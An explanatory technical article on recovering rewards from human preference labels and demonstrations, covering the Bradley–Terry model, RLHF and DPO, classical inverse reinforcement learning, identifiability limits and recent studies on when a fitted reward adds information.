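# Recovering the reward behind human preferences, and whether it holds more information than the preference labels

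## What a reward is and how it relates to a preference

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually finish training a model with human judgments of its answers. In many of these judgments, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers commonly assume that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward, and that raters tend to choose the answer with the higher score. They can then estimate the scores statistically from many choices. The estimate can assign a score to any answer, and developers who train on it often get better models than those who train on the choices directly. It is less obvious whether the estimate contains more information than the choices.

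In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

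Researchers call the question a prompt and each answer a response. A policy is the model that produces responses, treated as a probability distribution over them. Given this prompt, it assigns some probability to the two words "Jacob Zuma", some to a sentence about Ramaphosa, and a little to every other string of text. A preference label records only that the rater chose the second response over the first. It omits the reason, which could be the name, the caution or the length, and how much better the rater thought the second response was.

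A reward function assigns a number to each response to a prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. The rules of a board game supply one, since a win is worth more than a loss, but most of what people ask a language model to write has no comparable rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore describes language model training as a decision problem in which the reward is missing and developers have to fill it in from human data, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour.

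Researchers usually assume that a reward function lies behind people's choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, posit a latent reward, "which we do not have access to", that generates the preferences. This reward is "true" only in the sense that it accounts for what raters choose. Whether their choices are a good guide to quality is a separate question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that testing a model with the same raters who trained it shows a good fit to their judgments, but leaves open whether those judgments "capture what we really care about".

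A single preference label can leave out much of the information about the true reward. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each judged by 22 raters. The raters split 11 to 11 on the first pair, about a road trip across the United States, but all chose the same summary in the second, about a relationship with a married man. One label per pair would not have shown this difference in agreement.

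### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices back to rewards takes a rule for how often a rater picks the better response. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap r₁ − r₂ of 0 gives a probability of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, that the rater picks the first response. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 1/(1 + 0.05), about 95%. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only seven. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks the first response.

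*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two raters each independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore requires p of about 0.84. This corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 if all pairs are equally hard, though the road-trip votes show that they aren't. Treating 72.6% as p itself would give a gap of only about 1.

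Zermelo proposed the model for chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls coming to it through taste tests, where there is no natural scale to measure on and tasters tire quickly. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments for the logistic curve, and one of the simplest starts from odds. Suppose A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C. If odds multiply along the chain, A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a quantity that adds up along every chain has to be a difference between two strengths, one for each item, and these strengths are the rewards. The rival Thurstone–Mosteller model uses a curve from the normal distribution instead, and in practice the two usually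 give very similar fits.

The formula gives each item a single reward, the same for every rater. Bradley and Terry's 1952 data show how this can go wrong. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. When the two judges' choices are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and Bradley's test shows no clear difference between them. Rewards fitted to the pooled labels would be nearly equal for the three diets, which describes neither judge's preferences well.

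### From labels to a trained model

Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a reward function to labels, selects the candidate function under which the recorded labels were most probable. If a rater chose response A over response B, a candidate that scores A one unit above B gave that label a probability of 0.73, and a candidate that scores A one unit below B gave it 0.27. The estimate is the candidate with the largest product of these probabilities over the whole dataset. For a single pair with many votes, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0 if the votes split 11 to 11 and about 1 if they split 16 to 6. A unanimous vote of 22 to 0, taken alone, has no finite best gap, because a larger gap always makes the vote more probable.

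Developers then want a policy that scores well on the estimate without straying far from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. Training subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a response that the policy has made ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

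Two-stage training, which most of the literature calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits an explicit reward model to human preferences and then uses it to train a policy. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the final layer of a language model with a single numerical output and fitted the model by maximum likelihood so that it tended to score the preferred response higher. In the second stage, the policy wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty. No rater read these responses during that stage. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

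Direct training fits the policy to preference labels without training a separate reward model. The main example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same KL-penalised objective. DPO gives each response an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference policy's. It puts the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy by maximum likelihood, so the policy itself serves as the reward model. For each labelled pair, training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference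 in implicit reward grows by β times the logarithm of 4, about 1.4β. DPO does all this without generating new responses during training.

An explicit reward model also has a use that requires no policy training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the top-scoring one. Raising n increases the chance that at least one response is very good, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also increases the chance that one gets a high score by mistake.

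### The true reward and the learned estimate

Training a reward model on preference labels and then training a policy on that reward has repeatedly outperformed training the policy directly on the labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling because a reward model can only lose information that was in the labels, and responses sampled from the policy cannot create any. There are exceptions. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO, which trains directly on the labels, did as well as two-stage training or better. But the pattern is strong enough to need an explanation, and a natural candidate is that the reward contains something the labels lack.

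The true reward holds more information than a finite set of preference labels. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, call this reward r* and use separate symbols for the reward that two-stage training fits and the one a DPO policy defines. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who knew r* could compute the probability of every possible label on every pair, including pairs that no rater has seen, and could simulate as many labels as they liked. A finite set of labels determines r* only roughly and gives no direct information about pairs outside the set.

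Nobody knows r*, so developers compute an estimate, r̂, from the labels and the pretrained model on which the fitting began. Both r* and r̂ assign a number to every response, so they are easy to confuse. A reward model's score of 2.3 is a prediction about raters, extrapolated from the choices they made, rather than a measurement of quality.

### Three senses of "more information"

Even with r* and r̂ apart, people who claim that a reward is more informative than labels can mean different things.

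They may mean more evidence about what people want. Suppose someone with unlimited time to reason already has every label, the pretrained model and the fitting procedure. New evidence is anything that could still change this person's mind about the raters' preferences. A new comparison would count, as would the other 21 votes on the road-trip summaries for someone who had seen only one. A score from r̂ would not, because this person could compute it from what they already have.

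Unlike this reasoner, real learners have limited computing time and can represent only a limited set of functions, so they may fail to extract all the information in the evidence they are given. So the claim may be that a reward model puts the same evidence into a form that a limited learner can use. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, where filling in more squares makes the puzzle easier even when the given squares already determine the solution. Their experiments are evidence against one version of this idea, in which extra scored responses simply make the computation easier. They favour another version, in which a function that scores responses may be simpler than a policy that generates them, and so easier to learn from the same labels.

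The third meaning is just more numbers per training example, and it is easy to overcount the information they add. When one of Ouyang and colleagues' raters ranked nine responses, the ranking yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. Nine items have 362,880 possible orders, so a strict ranking can carry at most about 18.5 bits (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), roughly half of what 36 independent labels could carry. Because the comparisons overlapped, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues had a policy write 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the policy on the top and bottom of the list. The 25 scores ordered 300 pairs without a human rater reading any of them. The policy still improved, so if information explains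 the gain, it must be because of the information's form.

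## Inferring a reward from behaviour

People reveal what they want through their actions, such as which road they take home, as well as by comparing answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) mentions that researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals as well as people. The classical methods date from 2000 to 2008, and researchers found early on that the same behaviour fits many different rewards, a problem that also affects preference labels.

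### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with an agent that behaves optimally, so that no other behaviour would earn it more reward in the long run. The agent moves between states of the world by taking actions, and each state carries a reward. The value V of a state is the reward there plus the rewards of the states that the agent will visit afterwards, which count for less by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) with every step. The agent's policy π is optimal if its action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

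Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to s′, and the sums run over all next states s′. Since V is a sum of rewards, the condition is a list of linear inequalities. Any reward that satisfies them all could be the agent's.

Suppose an agent can be in a kitchen or a study, and at each step can stay or cross to the other room. It always goes to the study and stays there. The study's value is its reward plus γ times the study's value, because the agent stays. The kitchen's value is its own reward plus the same second term, because the agent crosses at once. The second terms cancel when the two values are compared, so this behaviour is optimal if r(study) ≥ r(kitchen). Rewards of 1 for the study and 0 for the kitchen satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 0, or −3 and −7.

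Rewards of 0 and 0 satisfy it too. If every state has a reward of zero, every state also has a value of zero, and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. This holds in any environment and for any policy, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with all behaviour.

Ng and Russell's remedy is to prefer a reward under which the observed action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. They cap the size of the rewards and maximise the sum of the margins over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. In the two rooms, the margins add up to 2(r(study) − r(kitchen)). With a cap of 1 and any λ below 2, the best choice is 1 for the study and −1 for the kitchen. With λ above 2, it is zero for both rooms again. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's choice of λ. Ng and Russell call their rules "natural heuristics".

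### Matching what the behaviour achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a learner can perform as well as an expert without identifying the right reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state. In driving, these might be the car's lane and whether it has just hit something. A policy's count for each feature is the total it accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. The policy's total reward is the weighted sum of these counts, so a learner whose counts match the expert's earns as much as the expert, whatever the weights are.

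Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. When no weights give the expert a margin above a small threshold, some mixture of the policies found so far nearly matches the expert's counts.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a highway simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm reproduced the general style every time. It gave collisions a weight of +0.23 for a driver who was trying to hit other cars and −0.08 for a careful driver. These signs make sense, but the theory guarantees only the policy's performance, not the weights.

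### Behaviour as evidence

Real agents make mistakes, and a method that assumes optimal behaviour has no good way to treat them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that better actions are more likely:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably it picks good actions. The researcher starts with a prior, which assigns each candidate reward a probability before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward. Rescaling the results gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reward given the behaviour.

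The zero reward now fits the agent's behaviour poorly, because it makes staying and crossing equally likely in both rooms. Ten moves that all fit the agent's habit then have a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. A reward under which the agent makes the better move 90% of the time gives the same ten moves a probability of 0.35. But adding 5 to the reward of both rooms changes none of these probabilities, so only the prior can distinguish the original reward from the shifted one. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero, which makes the penalty λ an assumption about which rewards are common.

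A posterior also represents the uncertainty that remains about the reward after observing the behaviour. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, an agent keeps taking an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Any of the three could be the reason it takes the action. They prove that a learner that must act despite such uncertainty minimises its expected loss by optimising the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Estimating the posterior takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate means working out the optimal behaviour for it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduces the computation needed for each step and extends the approach to continuous environments.

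Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula from feature counts. Many different mixtures of paths can have the same counts as the expert's. They choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow and so adds no preference of its own. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

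P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a descendant of this method as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

The two formulas can disagree when there are several steps. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which start on the same road. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the traffic. Ramachandran and Amir's model splits the traffic at the first junction, so the route that starts alone gets half and the other two get a quarter each. On trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the maximum-entropy model's predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the junction-by-junction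 model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. With a single step there is only one junction, so the two formulas agree.

Suppose an agent making a single-step decision picks A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. Under the maximum-entropy model, each option's reward is the logarithm of its probability plus a shared constant that the data cannot determine. Setting C's reward to 0 gives A a reward of ln(66.5/9.0) = 2 and B a reward of ln(24.5/9.0) = 1. If the agent could choose only between A and B, it would pick A with probability 66.5/(66.5 + 24.5), or 73%. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability for a reward gap of 1, so choices among all three options and pairwise comparisons lead to the same rewards.

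This step from three options to two assumes that removing C leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. If C were a lightly reworded copy of B, an agent that used to pick C would probably switch to B, and the true figure would be nearer 66.5%.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the formula to many other kinds of human feedback. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options C:

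P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over all options c′ in C

Here r(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. (This is not the β in the KL penalty.) When someone switches off a robot, the options are letting it carry on and making it stand still. A demonstration is a choice from all possible behaviours, and a preference label is a choice between two. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so if the agent in the example had a β of 2, its rewards would be 1, 0.5 and 0.

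### Why recover a reward instead of copying

A simpler alternative is to train a policy to copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng object that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment tests the first of these qualities. The grid has 16,384 cells divided into 64 regions, and every cell in a region has the same reward, so 64 numbers describe the reward while a policy must give an action for every cell. A learner that inferred the reward weights needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than one that copied the expert where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere. They also prove that the number of demonstrations their method needs grows with the number of features but doesn't depend on the number of states.

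The taxi study shows how a reward transfers to new situations. Ziebart and colleagues describe each route through a network of more than 300,000 road segments with 22 quantities, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They assume that drivers weigh these the same way wherever they are going, so every trip helps to estimate one set of weights. The weights can then rank routes to an address that no driver in the data visited, or routes around a closed bridge, where a record of which way drivers turned at each junction would help much less.

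None of this requires the reward to hold more evidence than the demonstrations. The learner in the grid also had information about how the moves worked and which regions shared a reward, and it assumed that the expert was trying to earn reward. It used these premises to fill in the cells that the expert never visited. The argument from succinctness resembles the generation–verification gap, Swamy and colleagues' idea that scoring responses can be simpler than producing them.

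Transfer can also fail because of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. A driver who always takes the bridge may like short routes or the view. Both rewards fit the driver's behaviour equally well until the bridge closes, when they lead to different detours. Some changes to a reward, known as potential shaping, never alter the optimal policy, but others affect it once the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can remove much of the ambiguity, provided the agent follows a known maximum-entropy rule.

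### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that proviso. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner picks the best action, while a flawed one might be impatient or misjudge risks. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

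Different rewards can explain the behaviour of the agent that picks A, B and C with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit if the agent leans towards high rewards. Rewards of −2, −1 and 0 fit exactly as well if it leans equally strongly towards low ones. Rewards of zero fit if its planner ignores rewards and picks with those three probabilities. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same probabilities.

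Choosing the simplest account is unlikely to pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any correct pair can generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. A sensible account of a person, with real goals and a realistic list of biases, contains more information than the behaviour alone and is likely to need a longer program. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so even if the sensible account were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

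One reply is that nobody infers rewards from behaviour and simplicity alone. AIhub points out that any inference from a policy to a reward needs an assumption about how the two relate, and all the classical methods make one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they claim that the assumption has to come from outside the behaviour, and that if it is wrong, the behaviour may not reveal the error.

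Another reply is to study people's mistakes where their goals are known. Someone paid to win at chess presumably wants to win, so their losing moves reveal how they plan. An observer can then use that knowledge in tasks where the goal is unknown. This helps if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, which is also an assumption, but a weaker one than perfect rationality.

Preference labels avoid the most extreme version of the problem. A rater asked to mark the better answer is very unlikely to mark the worse one on purpose, so the sign of the reward is rarely in doubt. But raters can still make subtler mistakes. If they tend to choose longer answers, they may value the extra detail or they may be mistaking length for quality. The labels can look identical in both cases, and a reward model fitted to them will score length highly either way.

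### One-step inference for language models

A chess player's choice between two moves depends on what each would lead to, so inferring a reward from that choice means working out the rest of the game for every candidate reward. Most preference training for language models avoids this by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. An action's long-run value then equals its reward, so inferring the reward requires no planning.

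Comparisons remove the other computationally demanding part of the calculation. The denominator of Jeon and colleagues' formula sums over every possible response for a demonstration, but over only two for a comparison. With β set to 1, the formula for a comparison becomes exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which equals σ(r₁ − r₂), the Bradley–Terry formula. Inverse reinforcement learning then only requires finding scores whose differences predict the labels. This simplification is less natural for a model that works as an agent over many steps, because a rater may judge one action by what it made possible later.

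In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) infer a reward from demonstrations without any preference labels. GPT-5.1, not humans, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The method, PARED, avoids the sum over all responses by training a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. The researchers refit the classifier as the policy changes.

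The classifier can use only eight numbers for each response, along with their squares and products: the response's length, five proportions that describe its topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. Once the averages of all these quantities match those of the demonstrations, the classifier can do no better than chance and the reward becomes constant. This makes PARED closely related to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

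Wiliński and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters in several ways. They then had a different language model compare the trained models' responses with the original's, and they excluded ties.

| Training on 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Copying, then DPO with demonstrations as the chosen responses | 82.0% |
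| Copying, then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than copying, but it improved a model already trained to copy them. With only 500, PARED alone beat copying by 64.6% to 57.9%, as we would expect from the argument from succinctness. Its lead over DPO is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

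Not all of the gain comes from the demonstrations, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores add another model's judgment, which the demonstrations don't contain. Used alone as a reward, those scores did worse than PARED for Qwen. They did better for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, with a win rate of 75.9% after copying, against PARED's 61.8%.

Refitting the classifier also mattered. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it after the first fit, the policy that had already copied the demonstrations learned to write longer responses because they scored higher. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the demonstrations averaged 532, and its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% with refitting. The frozen reward was based on how the demonstrations differed from the policy's early responses, and those differences changed as the policy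 changed. Leaving length out of the features prevented most of this drop in win rate, with the frozen version reaching 83.7%.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tested whether inference recovers a known reward. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then made 20,000 pairs of responses, each with one from before this training and one from after, labelled the later one as preferred, and tried to recover the reward from the pairs. Their failure-aware method gives extra weight to pairs that the current estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a clearer separation between the two responses' scores in those pairs.

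When Patel and colleagues retrained an original model on the recovered reward, about 6% of its responses were toxic, compared with about 9% using a reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% using the toxicity classifier itself. They attribute the improvement over the standard method to reduced ambiguity, and prove that stricter requirements on some pairs shrink the set of rewards that fit. But the smaller set may not contain the true reward, and their measurements suggest that this matters.

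One version of the method uses the estimate's own scores to find the difficult pairs, so it relies on the same evidence as the standard method. Its maximum-entropy form separated toxic from non-toxic responses better, with a rise from 0.885 to 0.922 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But its scores were further from the true reward, with the distance, adjusted for shift and scale, rising from 0.709 to 0.822. Patel and colleagues write that this version had the lowest distance, which does not match their own figures. The version that came closer, at 0.628, also used toxicity labels for individual responses, which were new evidence about the reward.

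## Fitting a reward to pairwise comparisons

When each response counts as a single action, inferring a reward becomes an ordinary prediction task. Each record contains a prompt, the response the rater chose and the one they rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep learning. Agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games while people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A neural network learned a reward from the comparisons, and the agents learned to earn that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, whose reward is hard to write by hand.

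### The loss and its effect on one pair

A reward model for text starts as a pretrained language model. For any prompt and response, the language model computes a long list of numbers, called features, which it would normally use to predict the next word. Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The new final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. The loss for one record is

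loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the chosen response and y₋ the rejected one. The loss is 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 units higher, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 3.05 if the chosen response scores 3 units lower. Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels. If the features stay fixed, the procedure is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences between the two responses' features. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning, is frank about why people use it: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits the Bradley–Terry model with giving a simple loss, and lists fatigue, expertise and conflicting values among the influences on labels that it leaves out.

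Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The size of each step depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap, which is the predicted probability of the rater's choice minus 1. If the model scores the chosen response one unit higher than the other, it gives that choice a probability of 0.73, so the gap gets an upward push of 0.27. The push is 0.73 if the model scores the chosen response one unit lower, and only 0.05 if it scores it three units higher. When raters disagree about a pair, their labels push the gap in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel once the predicted probability of each response equals its share of the votes.

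A step also changes the scores of responses that no rater has seen. With fixed features, each step adds to the weights a multiple of the difference between the chosen response's features and the rejected one's. If the chosen response cites a source and the rejected one doesn't, and some of the features track citations, answers that cite sources will score slightly higher on unrelated prompts too. Thousands of labels about different prompts contribute to one set of weights, so a reward model can score an answer to a new prompt that has no labels.

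Raters also give answers that don't fit the formula. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a single careless label cannot have a huge effect on the loss.

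### Predicting a comparison that nobody made

Suppose raters choose response A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The fitted score gaps are ln(0.73/0.27), about 1, and ln(0.88/0.12), about 2. Since each response has only one score, the gaps add, and the gap between A and C is about 3. The model therefore predicts that raters would choose A over C about 95% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

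Only part of this prediction comes from the labels. If we knew only the two percentages, any figure for A against C would be possible. If we also knew that each rater ranks the three responses consistently, at least 61% would have to prefer A to C, because at least that many must prefer both A to B and B to C (73 + 88 − 100). The 95% figure requires the stronger assumption that one score per response explains everyone's choices, and it also depends on the logistic curve. The normal curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model gives 96% from the same labels, and the logistic curve gives 93% if we assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that 10% of answers are random.

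If the assumption is right, a few labels per response can replace labels on all 36 pairs of nine responses, because eight gaps determine the nine scores up to a shared constant. The 95% follows from the two percentages and the assumption, so it is not new evidence about the raters.

### When one score per response is enough

Developers can check this assumption against the data to some extent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead of a hidden reward. They define the conditional preference distribution, which is the share of the records about a pair in which y beat y′:

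ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a record has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. The definition makes sense whether or not the raters' choices follow any reward.

A Bradley–Terry reward can represent these preferences exactly when the odds for each pair, P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y), equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then the logarithm of h. The odds around any loop of responses must therefore multiply to 1. In the example, the odds are 2.7 for A over B and 7.3 for B over C, so the odds for C over A must be about 1 to 20. If raters compared A with C and the odds were very different, no single set of scores would fit.

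Pukdee and colleagues also connect this condition to how the dataset was generated. Suppose that for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions p₊ and p₋. One score per response is then always enough, and it equals ln(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)). A response that appears three times as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preferences a Bradley–Terry reward can represent could have come from a dataset of this kind.

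Developers can meet the condition by taking the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The reward then measures how typical a response is of the strong model compared with the weak one, which is useful only if the strong model's tendencies are worth rewarding. If developers instead make each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

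Fitting still produces a reward when the condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's predictions. The weight of each pair is how often the dataset compares it. With unlimited data, the fit therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, which they call a KL projection. (DPO makes a similar projection onto the rewards that its policy can express.)

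An experiment compared two sets of synthetic preferences that have the same closest reward. The first set follows the Bradley–Terry model and the second does not. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached that reward in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second. More comparisons cannot remove all of the remaining error for the second set, because no scores can express those preferences under the model.

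### How many comparisons the fit needs

Even when one score is enough, a limited number of labels may not determine the scores well. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that matter. One is the margin, the true gap between two responses' rewards. The fitted scores order a pair correctly whenever the error in the fitted gap is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates suffice when the margin is wide.

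The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons tie the responses together. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B changes none of the predictions for the training pairs. The data cannot say whether A is better than C, and the connectivity is zero. In general, Pukdee and colleagues take any two candidate rewards f and g and calculate

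E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

where Δf and Δg are the score gaps that the candidates give to a pair in the training data, and the variance is over the responses that the reward model will have to score. Connectivity is the lowest value that any two candidates can produce. A low value means that two rewards can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the responses that matter.

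In the earlier example, where raters compared A with B and B with C equally often, the connectivity is 1.5. Spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over all three pairs raises it to 3. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error in the gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity, so this change would halve the limit.

Their synthetic experiments used 16 items and a known reward. When they spaced the rewards evenly without changing the order, the narrowest margins widened and the fitted model ranked more pairs correctly, especially with few labels. They then varied the rejected responses. Connectivity was about 3.3 when these were drawn at random, but 0.03 when nearly all were very poor and 0.006 when nearly all were among the best. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, although high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the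 rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

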